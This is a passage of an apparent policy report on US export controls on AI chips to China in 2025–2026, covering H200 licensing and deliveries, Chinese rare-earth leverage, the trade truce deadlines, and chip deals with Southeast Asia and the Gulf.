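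An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory checks the chip's speed, memory and connections against the licence, which would catch an exporter trying to pass off a faster chip as an H200. The test can't show how the buyer will use the chip.

BIS requires the Chinese customer to describe its physical security and screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. If the customer rents the chips out, it may not pass on model weights trained on them to users it hasn't disclosed, unless BIS agrees. IAPS doubts that anyone can enforce these conditions, because a buyer in China could move the chips or share access without the exporter finding out. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October despite being on a US blacklist, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says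 Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). This would mean that the licence conditions had failed only if the university got the chips from a licensed importer rather than a smuggler.

The 25% tariff on these chips isn't in the rule, but the rule made it possible. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, and chips going straight from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore had to bring the chips into the United States first, where the government collected the tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff is easier to defend in court than the 15% payment for the H20.

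### How many chips arrived

American licences far exceeded Chinese deliveries.

| Stage | Chips | When |
|---|---|---|
| Requested from BIS | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Approved by BIS | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| Delivered to large internet companies | About 10,000 each | By November 2026 |

The first two figures, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November, cover AMD's MI325X as well as the H200. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as companies allegedly backed by the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the approvals. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*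 (2026), McGuire called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had carried out a serious security review.

The number approved is within about 1% of 890,000, the maximum IAPS had calculated under the cap. That could be a coincidence, since the cap limits exports, not licences. But it would also be consistent with officials approving nearly everything the cap allowed, which would make the cap the main limit.

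Beijing then limited the flow much further. By May about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries after Beijing began to grant import licences case by case. Most of each company's allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). The companies couldn't easily take them to Malaysia instead, because BIS still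 presumes denial of export licences for Chinese-owned data centres abroad.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. This covers all licensed Hopper-generation products, so the H200's share is unknown (Financial Express, 2026). Even so, the figure seems too low to include 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia had shipped very few before July, and 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would cost only $4,000 each, far less than an H200. At a more plausible $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, or close to 10,000 for each of ten licensed companies. Many of the 600,000 may therefore be chips that Nvidia had not yet booked as sales, or even allowances for chips it had not yet shipped.

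Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang had resigned five days earlier, and the remote access rule had come out the day before. The halt cost Nvidia little, since the $2.4 billion was about 2% of its revenue that quarter. Huang returned on 23 November, but Nvidia had not announced a restart by 4 December.

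This episode weakens McGuire's explanation of the H20 refusal, because Beijing gained access to a much better chip and still kept most of the supply out. It may have been holding out for Blackwell, which Nvidia had also asked to sell and Trump had refused to allow. A simpler explanation is that Beijing let in enough H200s to help its leading labs and reserved the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers.

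### Would Chinese chipmakers have lost orders?

Chinese companies want American chips. They asked for 3.4 million in six months, and smuggled ones sell for several times the usual price. Huang seems to be right about what buyers would choose, but this demand is hard to reconcile with his claim, quoted in NDTV's *'Turning China Into Enemy Not The Best Answer'* (2026), that the computing power behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos is "abundantly available in China".

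American chip sales to China would not necessarily have reduced Huawei's sales. Foreign chips take orders from a domestic maker only if it has chips it can't otherwise sell, and Huawei has too little memory to make enough chips for its existing demand. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, thezvi makes this point in reply to Huang, arguing that with computing power short everywhere and Chinese production so limited, there is no real competition for sales yet.

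The committee's figures suggest that if both governments had let in all 879,868 approved chips, Chinese companies would still have been 2.5 million chips short of what they had requested. That shortfall is more than twice the computing power that all Chinese designers will produce this year. Companies that expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need, but even if these companies needed only half of what they requested, the unmet demand would be about 800,000 H100e, or three-quarters of Chinese output.

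Selling more American chips to China would have pushed down Huawei's prices. Huawei could hardly have raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60% this year if hundreds of thousands of H200s had been on the market. Lower prices would have left it with less to spend on new designs, although the state could make up the shortfall.

Selling American chips may deprive Chinese chipmakers of feedback, because the best engineers' choice of chips determines who gets it. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia after its failed R2 run delayed the work of making Huawei's Ascend chips good enough. If DeepSeek had plenty of H200s, it might not be training V5 on Ascend now. This is the strongest part of the case for selling, but the H200 episode weakens it too, because Beijing can limit imports to make its companies use Ascend, as it has done.

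The argument that American chips take orders from Chinese chipmakers could become stronger towards the end of the decade. If CXMT expands its HBM output as quickly as SemiAnalysis forecasts, Huawei may for the first time be able to make more chips than it can sell. Cheap American chips would then take sales from it, but Beijing would also have more reason than ever to keep them out.

### What the controls added to an older drive

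China's drive to replace foreign chips began long before the controls. The state set up its main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014 with about 140 billion yuan. A year later, the Made in China 2025 industrial plan aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in key components, a goal commonly applied to chips. The Big Fund raised about 200 billion yuan more in 2019, months after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List.

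A third round of $47 billion followed in May 2024. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, cites it alongside Beijing's efforts to steer companies away from Nvidia, and concludes that American controls are building the rival Washington fears. His evidence can support the other side just as well. If Beijing was doing both for its own reasons, Chinese chipmakers would have had state money and customers without the controls.

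The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, estimates that the Chinese government will have put well over $150 billion into the industry between 2014 and 2030. Over 16 years, $150 billion is about $9 billion a year, or roughly three-quarters of SMIC's current annual revenue. That much money can keep unprofitable firms in business for a long time, but it did not achieve the target. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards more than 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Rasser thinks that is possible for older chips and packaging but not for the processors that train AI models.

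American export controls brought Chinese chip suppliers more customers. Before 2022, China's big internet companies bought Nvidia's chips, and state investment in Chinese suppliers gave those companies little reason to switch. The change is clearest in chipmaking tools, where Chinese suppliers won most of their present share of the home market after 2021, although the state's Big Fund was set up in 2014. Some of that growth must come from earlier investment, but a fab that fears losing its American supplier will accept a worse Chinese tool, and its complaints help the toolmaker improve.

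Beijing has also created demand for Chinese suppliers by ordering buyers to use them. Reuters reported in late 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. The order to data centres came while Washington was willing to allow sales of the H20, so a lack of American chips is unlikely to explain it. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, adds that Beijing can make imports conditional on purchases of Chinese chips. The memo finds no sign that the H200 sales changed China's course.

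The chipmakers' recent profits are weaker evidence about the effect of the controls than they seem. SMIC's net profit rose 123% in the third quarter, but Ma reports that demand grew faster than expected for power-management chips, specialised memory and controllers, none of which are AI processors. SMIC's sales to Chinese customers grew 7% from the previous quarter, while sales elsewhere were roughly flat. Its co-chief executive expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that lasts until at least the middle of 2028, and a company in that position can raise prices regardless of US policy. CXMT has earned its margins on ordinary memory during a worldwide shortage.

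A ban on Nvidia's best chips sends customers to Huawei, but a ban on high-bandwidth memory and lithography tools keeps Huawei from serving them all. Sanders considers stricter enforcement of the equipment controls the most important step for keeping China's AI chip industry behind. Selling H200s would do much less to hold the industry back, because Huawei is short of parts.

### Dependence as leverage

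Selling chips to China gives Washington leverage only if China is willing to depend on them, and it might not be. In July 2025, when CNN's Fareed Zakaria asked whether the Chinese military might use Nvidia's chips, Huang replied that the military wouldn't build on American technology because the supply could be "limited at any time". Beijing could discourage ByteDance and Tencent from relying on American chips for the same reason.

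A government can threaten to withhold a product many times, but actually withholding it encourages the buyer to look elsewhere. The United States had just shown this by cutting off the H20 in April and restoring it in July, and Beijing's campaign against Nvidia followed within weeks. The November halt must have given Chinese customers more reason to look elsewhere, because the supplier itself stopped deliveries during a scandal in which they had no part.

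Washington may also be reluctant to use such leverage. According to the House committee, Nvidia passed the Commerce Department's draft licence conditions to Alibaba and ByteDance early this year, and they sent back edits. Commerce says it is normal to discuss conditions with applicants, and it is unclear whether it kept any of the edits. Washington also collects a 25% tariff on each chip, so it would lose revenue if it stopped the sales.

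Beijing's choices suggest that the United States has more influence over China's chip industry through HBM than through finished chips. Beijing asked for HBM in the 2025 trade talks, which would have gone into Huawei's chips, but it turned away finished Nvidia chips, which would have competed with them.

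## What can China withhold in return?

China refines most of the world's supply of several materials that chip factories use in small amounts. Its plants also package many of the cheap, older chips used in cars and machines, and its government decides which foreign companies may sell in the Chinese market. China has used all three to put pressure on the United States or its allies.

| Means of pressure | China's share of supply | Substitutes | Time to replace |
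|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% of primary output | Silicon, in some power and radio chips | Probably a few years |
| Germanium | About 60%, on older figures | Silicon, in some electronics | Probably a few years |
| Heavy rare earths, including yttrium | About 99% of separation capacity | Few that work as well | Small volumes already; more, including yttrium, planned for 2027–28 |
| Graphite | About 80% of natural graphite | Synthetic graphite, also largely Chinese | Several years |
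| Older chips | Roughly a third of capacity | The same parts from other makers | Months, for testing and approval |
| Access to the Chinese market | Not applicable | Other customers | Short, while chips are scarce |

Only the rare-earth dates come from companies' published plans. The other times are rough judgements.

### From the mine to the chip factory

Nvidia and Huawei make their AI processors from silicon, so gallium and germanium affect AI hardware indirectly. Gallium goes into radio chips, lasers and efficient power converters. About 79% of American gallium consumption is as compound wafers such as gallium arsenide, according to the US Geological Survey's *Gallium Statistics and Information*. Fibre makers add germanium to the glass core of the optical cables that connect racks in a data centre. A shortage would probably delay the power supplies and data links before it delayed the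 processors.

China has a near-monopoly on gallium partly because other countries stopped producing it. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped between 2013 and 2016, leaving Japan and Russia as the remaining producers outside China. Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina, so a refinery can start producing it without a new mine. Companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea.

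Graphite gives China less leverage. It is used in batteries, including backup batteries for data centres, and in the furnaces that grow silicon crystals. In December 2024 Beijing tightened its checks on who in the United States would use it and for what, but did not ban exports. It suspended those checks in November 2025.

Yttrium, a rare earth, is the most serious case for chipmakers. Etching machines carve wafers with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also eats away the machines' own parts. Particles from those parts can fall on the wafer and ruin dies, so toolmakers coat the parts with yttrium compounds (王 2026, *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, on the Chinese news site Guancha). Jet-engine makers compete for the same supply because they use yttrium in the coatings that protect turbine blades from heat.

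The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that China mined 270,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025 and the United States 51,000. China's output was about 69% of the world total. Ore contains yttrium mixed with other rare earths, and separating them is harder than mining them. The consultancy CRU estimates that China has about 99% of the world's capacity for separating the heavier rare earths.

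Other countries had little reason to build that capacity, because the market was tiny. Japan bought 887 tonnes of Chinese yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2025. At the price inside China in November 2026, that would cost

887 × $9,144 ≈ $8 million.

In the same months of 2026, Japan received 18 tonnes of yttrium. The European price has reached about $1.15 million a tonne, 125 times the Chinese price. China gives up almost no income by withholding yttrium.

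So far, Beijing's controls have raised costs more than they have reduced chip production. Two North American coating companies paused production early this year, according to Reuters' *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce*, but chip output had not fallen. Kioxia, a Japanese memory maker, said recently that its production was unaffected. Coatings pass through several companies before they reach a chip factory, and large customers hold stocks, so a shortage may take a long time to affect chip production.

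Withholding yttrium can also hurt China. Japan's Mitsui Kinzoku opened a sales office in Shenyang in April, planning to buy Chinese yttrium, turn it into coatings in Japan and sell them back to China's chip-equipment industry. By August the company's president said it had none to spare for export to China.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Reuters that American chipmakers were also running low on scandium, which put next-generation 5G chips at risk. Exporters in China must declare the final user for nearly every rare earth that could help make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or the densest memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chipmakers still suffering from rare earth shortages, says report* (2026). A US official concluded that "it is precisely the semi industry being targeted".

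### Blow for blow, 2024–2025

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China announced that it would in principle allow no exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to the United States. Observers widely saw this as retaliation (VOA, 2026).

In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule covers exports to every country. China sent the United States 333 tonnes of yttrium products in the eight months before the rule and 17 tonnes in the eight months after.

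The next American step was the Affiliates Rule, which BIS put into force on 29 September 2025. Until then, a listed company's subsidiary could buy American goods freely if it was a separate legal entity and not on the list itself. The new rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed firms. BIS added the stakes together, so a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another was covered, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. Exporters now had to find out who owned a customer as well as check its name against the list.

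China answered on 9 October with far wider rare-earth controls. They covered products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). This broad coverage resembled that of the American foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software.

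#### Nexperia

The Affiliates Rule also contributed to a dispute over some of the simplest chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes diodes and transistors that often cost a few cents each. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the new rule also covered Nexperia. On 30 September the Dutch government took powers to block the company's decisions, citing fears that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. On 4 October Beijing barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting.

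Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of that output to China for packaging. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. Rival companies make nearly identical parts, but a carmaker has to test and approve each one, which usually takes months. Beijing began to grant exemptions in November, after the truce with Washington, and the Dutch suspended their order on 19 November. Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese units kept fighting over wafers and control in 2026.

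AI servers contain similar parts, so a wider ban could delay them too. But China could apply this pressure because Nexperia packaged chips there. SMIC sells mostly to Chinese customers, so a ban on its exports would affect far fewer foreign customers.

### What the truce suspended

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to suspend their countries' latest measures for about a year. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November. China suspended its October rare-earth controls and its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. According to the National Law Review (2025), China also promised general licences for American users of all these materials.

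China's April 2025 licence requirements and the American controls on chips and memory stayed in force. From November 2025 to September 2026, China shipped an average of 19.3 tonnes a month of the controlled rare-earth compounds and metals to the United States, 75% less than before April 2025, according to figures in finanzen.at's *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). Officials are one cause of the drop, and suppliers are another. 王 reports that some Chinese suppliers with licences won't ship because they fear the goods will end up with a forbidden user.

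The Affiliates Rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted to prolong its suspension. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce at the Washington summit in September, and on 5 November BIS issued a rule extending the suspension until 10 January 2027. BIS did not indicate whether it would change the Affiliates Rule before the suspension ends, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

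China extended the pause on its October controls to the same date. Its separate suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end on 27 November, but China extended it on 24 November. The current deadlines are as follows.

| Date | What happens unless the governments act |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | The truce on tariffs ends; the Affiliates Rule and China's October 2025 controls return |
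| 27 January 2027 | China's suspension of its minerals ban on the United States ends |
| 17 February 2027 | Foreign data centres need US licences to keep renting large amounts of compute to Chinese firms |

### Why Beijing is waiting

The November rule on remote access tested the truce. On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures should Washington "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, the ministry extended the minerals suspension, although it could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse.

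*China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, in The Straits Times, quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, who told Bloomberg that Beijing was "having some patience" while different US agencies worked out what they wanted. The damage from the chip rule depends on enforcement, which has hardly begun. Xi also has reasons to want calm abroad before a party leadership congress in 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch".

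Trump gave Beijing another reason to wait when he pressed Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called Huang's return "a huge victory" for the Chinese. China can also wait because the April licence requirements already keep yttrium scarce, and it can tighten them without a new measure.

Since then relations have worsened, but China has not responded directly to the chip rule. In late November Washington announced plans for 20% tariffs on Chinese goods, which is within the truce terms, but warned that it could double them if talks collapsed. On 30 November China announced that exports of certain advanced robots would require licences from 29 December. Bloomberg treated this as a response to July's American restrictions on foreign robots, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). The same day, three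 US agencies warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China. China's Commerce Ministry replied on 1 December, attacking the remote access rule but naming no countermeasure to it, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Beijing could also use access to its market as leverage. It can open regulatory reviews of American companies or tell Chinese companies not to buy from them. It can reward American companies with purchases too, as when a China Southern subsidiary agreed in November to buy 50 Boeing jets. This leverage is now weaker against chip companies, because Nvidia earns little in China and other customers would take its chips. Beijing can hardly shut out the makers of chipmaking equipment, because Chinese factories need their machines.

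### Does this leverage limit US chip policy?

The Affiliates Rule is the best evidence that China's rare-earth controls give it leverage over US export controls. BIS already had the rule in force and has now suspended it for more than a year in exchange for China's suspension of the rare-earth controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the July 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again to a deal over rare-earth magnets.

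But the leverage did not prevent the remote access rule. BIS released it two days before Trump joined Xi in Shenzhen and eleven days before the minerals suspension was due to expire. The Nvidia scandal had made a tough rule politically attractive, and Beijing then held back. So the leverage seems to restrain measures that the president can trade away, when he cares more about the truce than about pressure at home. It may restrain Congress less. The MATCH Act would put its restrictions into law, and the president could not suspend them as easily as a BIS rule. If he signed it in late December, China would choose its response just as both of its suspensions came up for renewal.

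How fast the leverage fades depends mostly on refining. Company plans do not support Trump's claim in November that the United States would "catch" China in rare earths within ten months. The Australian company Lynas has produced some separated heavy rare earths since May 2025. But the Japanese trading house Sojitz, which imports them from Lynas's Malaysian plant, expects no increase in medium and heavy rare earths before the second half of 2027. Lynas plans to start making yttrium at the plant in 2028, and the French company Solvay expects its first Brazilian raw material that year. USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide in November, but *Yttrium's 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* (Kern, 2026) describes this as samples from a demonstration plant for one customer to test.

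Lenders may hesitate to finance new rare earth supply at today's prices because they know prices will fall when that supply arrives or when Beijing relaxes its licensing. Governments have begun to reduce this risk by promising minimum prices. The Pentagon guarantees the American miner MP Materials $110 a kilogram for its main magnet materials for ten years, and Lynas had minimum prices for more than half its output by late October. Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will also stop buying magnets that contain Chinese rare earths from 1 January 2027. This gives new refiners a customer that can't go back to China for a lower price.

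China will therefore probably keep its hold on yttrium and the other heavy rare earths through 2028, and Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) cites an expectation that it will dominate the whole rare-earth chain until at least 2030. The United States and its allies may still replace Chinese yttrium before China can replace ASML's best machines, which Epoch AI does not expect to happen until after 2030. If so, Beijing has more bargaining power now than it will have at the end of the decade, and it has reason to seek lasting concessions on chips or memory before the shortage eases.

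## What happens to the supply of AI hardware in other countries?

Most countries make no AI chips and have no part in the dispute, and they can still buy American chips. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS enforces its licence requirement for the most advanced chips in three of its country groups, which include China, Russia and much of the Middle East. In November, BIS extended the requirement to five more countries. A company in Germany, Japan or India needs no licence unless it has a Chinese parent or plans to rent a lot of compute to Chinese customers. Its bigger problem is the wait for chips, because a few American companies buy most of the world's supply.

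### Licences for five countries

Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Officials judge each application partly on how well the buyer's country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS, according to the National Law Review. BIS can add countries to the list, which gives other governments a reason to police the chip trade before they are added.

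Companies with American parents need no licence, provided the US Bureau of Industry and Security gets a monthly report of each shipment that lists the buyer, its ultimate parent, the product, the quantity and the total processing performance. The economist Ramkishen Rajan said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, "Two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules."

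Singtel, Singapore's main telecoms company, has to apply for any more Nvidia chips, while the American company Digital Realty does not. Singtel rents the chips to public agencies and researchers, and has installed 4 of the 6 megawatts it planned. The other 2 megawatts would hold fewer than 900 of Nvidia's B300s, at about 430 per megawatt, the ratio in a recent Saudi order. Singtel expects little disruption.

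Chip designers in the five countries now also generally need BIS to approve or recognise them before a foreign fab will make their advanced chips, even if they have no Chinese owner or customer.

### Distributors, lenders and builders

Korea JoongAng Daily reports that some of Nvidia's distributors have gone further than the rule requires and won't sell to anyone who rents any compute to a Chinese company. Distributors with waiting lists lose little by turning these buyers away, but Southeast Asian operators that bought their first chips to serve Chinese tenants may now be unable to buy more for other customers.

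Lenders have slowed down too. Besides the $480 million loan for chips that would have served ByteDance, other Malaysian data centre deals went on hold. Some stopped before the rule came out, so the Megaspeed scandal and the expectation of tighter controls probably account for part of the slowdown. "If you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits," said Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. He expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months.

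Malaysia's economy as a whole should lose little. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the bank CIMB modelled a worst case with a six-month disruption to the country's data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. This would lower growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. For comparison, the economy grew 5.5% in the third quarter.

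Ownership of data centres may change more than the amount of construction. Malaysia had 117 approved data centre projects in November, of which 55 were operating. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand to shift towards American customers and towards operators without Chinese links. They say American cloud companies that face obstacles to building at home could bring more projects to Malaysia.

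### What Malaysian and Singaporean officials can see

BIS will judge Malaysia partly on its enforcement, and Malaysian officials lack the records to enforce much. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

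His ministry tightened its rules on re-exporting American AI chips in July, and it now plans to make data centres declare the controlled chips they import. A broader data centre bill should reach Parliament in 2027. But many operators rent out only space, power and cooling, so they may not know who uses the servers, and most have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, as the analyst Royce Tan points out in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

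Singapore starts from a better position, since Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says his government knows exactly how data centres there use their advanced chips and has offered to help American officials check. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* gives 2025 figures showing that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but only about 1% of its chips were in use there, because companies book their purchases in Singapore and have most of the chips delivered elsewhere. Officials can therefore count nearly every chip inside Singapore and still have little idea where the rest went. American officials inspected Megaspeed's site there in June 2025, and more than a year later its missing processors are still under criminal investigation.

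### The Gulf agreements

The US government used to block large chip orders from the Gulf because it feared the chips would end up in China. It changed this policy in 2025, and orders have since grown quickly.

| Country | Chips | Recipients | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, approved in 2025 | G42 | Free of licences until 6 April 2027 |
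| Saudi Arabia | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, approved in 2025 | Humain | New Nvidia deal for about 27,000 chips, partly provisional |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | QAI, 100,000; American-run data centres, 200,000 | Government agreement of 23 November |
| Israel | More than 200,000 by 2030 | Nvidia's partners | Company plan of 30 November |

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* describes the first two approvals, and The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) describes the Israeli plan.

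The Qatari limit is looser than the earlier ones because it caps the number of chips, not their computing power. The 2025 approvals capped computing power because they were for the equivalent of a named chip. The deal in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) offers "advanced chips" and names no model. Nvidia's Rubin does about 2.6 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as a B300, so 300,000 chips could provide about 2.6 times as much compute if Qatar waits for Rubin. The deal includes conditions on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS is to monitor compliance.

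The UAE has the best terms. In July BIS moved it into a favoured country group but kept the licence requirement for AI chips, with exceptions for UAE government agencies, the AI company G42, its cloud arm Core42, and eight American companies. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* names the eight as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other American companies need a licence to send AI chips to Abu Dhabi but not to their own data centres in Malaysia.

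G42 and Core42 will keep this status after 6 April 2027 only if they have become American companies or BIS has approved them again. They also can't use it to serve large Chinese tenants, because the exemption doesn't override BIS's end-use controls, which include the November rule on remote access. The UAE has promised to match its own data centre spending with investment in American ones.

Technical safeguards don't explain why the UAE did so much better than Malaysia, so other governments can't get the UAE's terms by improving their customs services. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran alongside the United States, and lobbied the White House for better treatment after the war began, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. G42's controlling figure, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, was also among the investors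 who agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Democrats call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies.

Saudi Arabia has approval for only a small share of the chips it plans to buy. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reports that Humain, the state-owned AI company, expected to need 400,000 chips over four years. The 2025 approval covered less than a tenth of that. Humain's October deal with Nvidia covers about 6,000 B300s this quarter and, subject to final agreements, about 21,000 Rubins from mid-2027, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). An unnamed American client will take 50 of the 70 megawatts of Rubins, or about 15,000 chips. More than half of the order will therefore add to the computing power of American companies, as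 will two-thirds of Qatar's allowance.

### The American AI Exports Program

The US government offers to help other countries buy American AI technology. The Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program in late 2025 and now calls it the American SI Exports Program, for "super intelligence". Groups of companies put together packages that cover chips and servers, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government promotes these packages to foreign buyers.

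Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that foreign companies may join the program unless they are in China or under Chinese ownership or control. Officials presume that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of its hardware, by value, is of US origin. Applicants must name a target market and the foreign competitors there, and their case is stronger where American involvement could sway a choice between American and Chinese technology.

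In November the department chose 33 groups led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, 2026). Salesforce, which sells business software, is in one of them (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Members can get introductions to foreign governments, referrals for federal finance and priority in licence reviews, but they are not guaranteed any quantity of chips.

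Winter-Levy and Tawil warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (June 2026) that the programme could become a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The list of winners does little to ease that concern, since Microsoft and IBM are already well known abroad. A faster review could still matter to a buyer like Singtel, because ordinary chip licences can take months, but it would not help buyers in countries where chips need no licence.

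### What China can offer

Huawei has been trying to sell Ascend systems abroad since at least 2025. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project on Ascend servers, then withdrew her remarks about Huawei. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand of its older 910B chips to customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand.

China has little more to offer other countries now. Huawei should make chips equivalent to about 880,000 H100s this year, and Chinese buyers already wait more than a year for the latest ones. Qatar's 300,000 chips would be equivalent to about 750,000 H100s if they were all B300s, or 85% of Huawei's annual output. An order of that size would leave little for Huawei's Chinese customers, whom Beijing has spent two years steering towards the company.

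Buyers of Huawei's Ascend chips also take a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS announced that using the chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but it soon softened this to a warning about the risk. BIS reasons that its foreign direct product rule probably covers the chips, so making or selling them needed a licence that nobody had. US rules forbid anyone to buy, use or service goods they know were made or moved illegally. China's Commerce Ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the warning could be breaking Chinese law.

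The threat of penalties for using Ascend chips has so far had more effect as a warning than as a punishment. BIS's *News and Updates* lists no penalty since mid-2025 for using one. The penalties it lists are for sales to Chinese companies. In June, for example, the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over sensors and software for Huawei.

China's open-weight models are much easier to export than its chips. A bank or ministry can download one and run it on whatever chips it has, including older Nvidia ones. A model with a trillion weights, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, or two standard eight-chip servers. The bank or ministry avoids the cost of training but needs more chips as its number of users grows. If it rented an American model over the internet, it would need no chips of its own, but it would depend on a foreign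 company to keep the service running and protect its data.

### The queue for chips and memory

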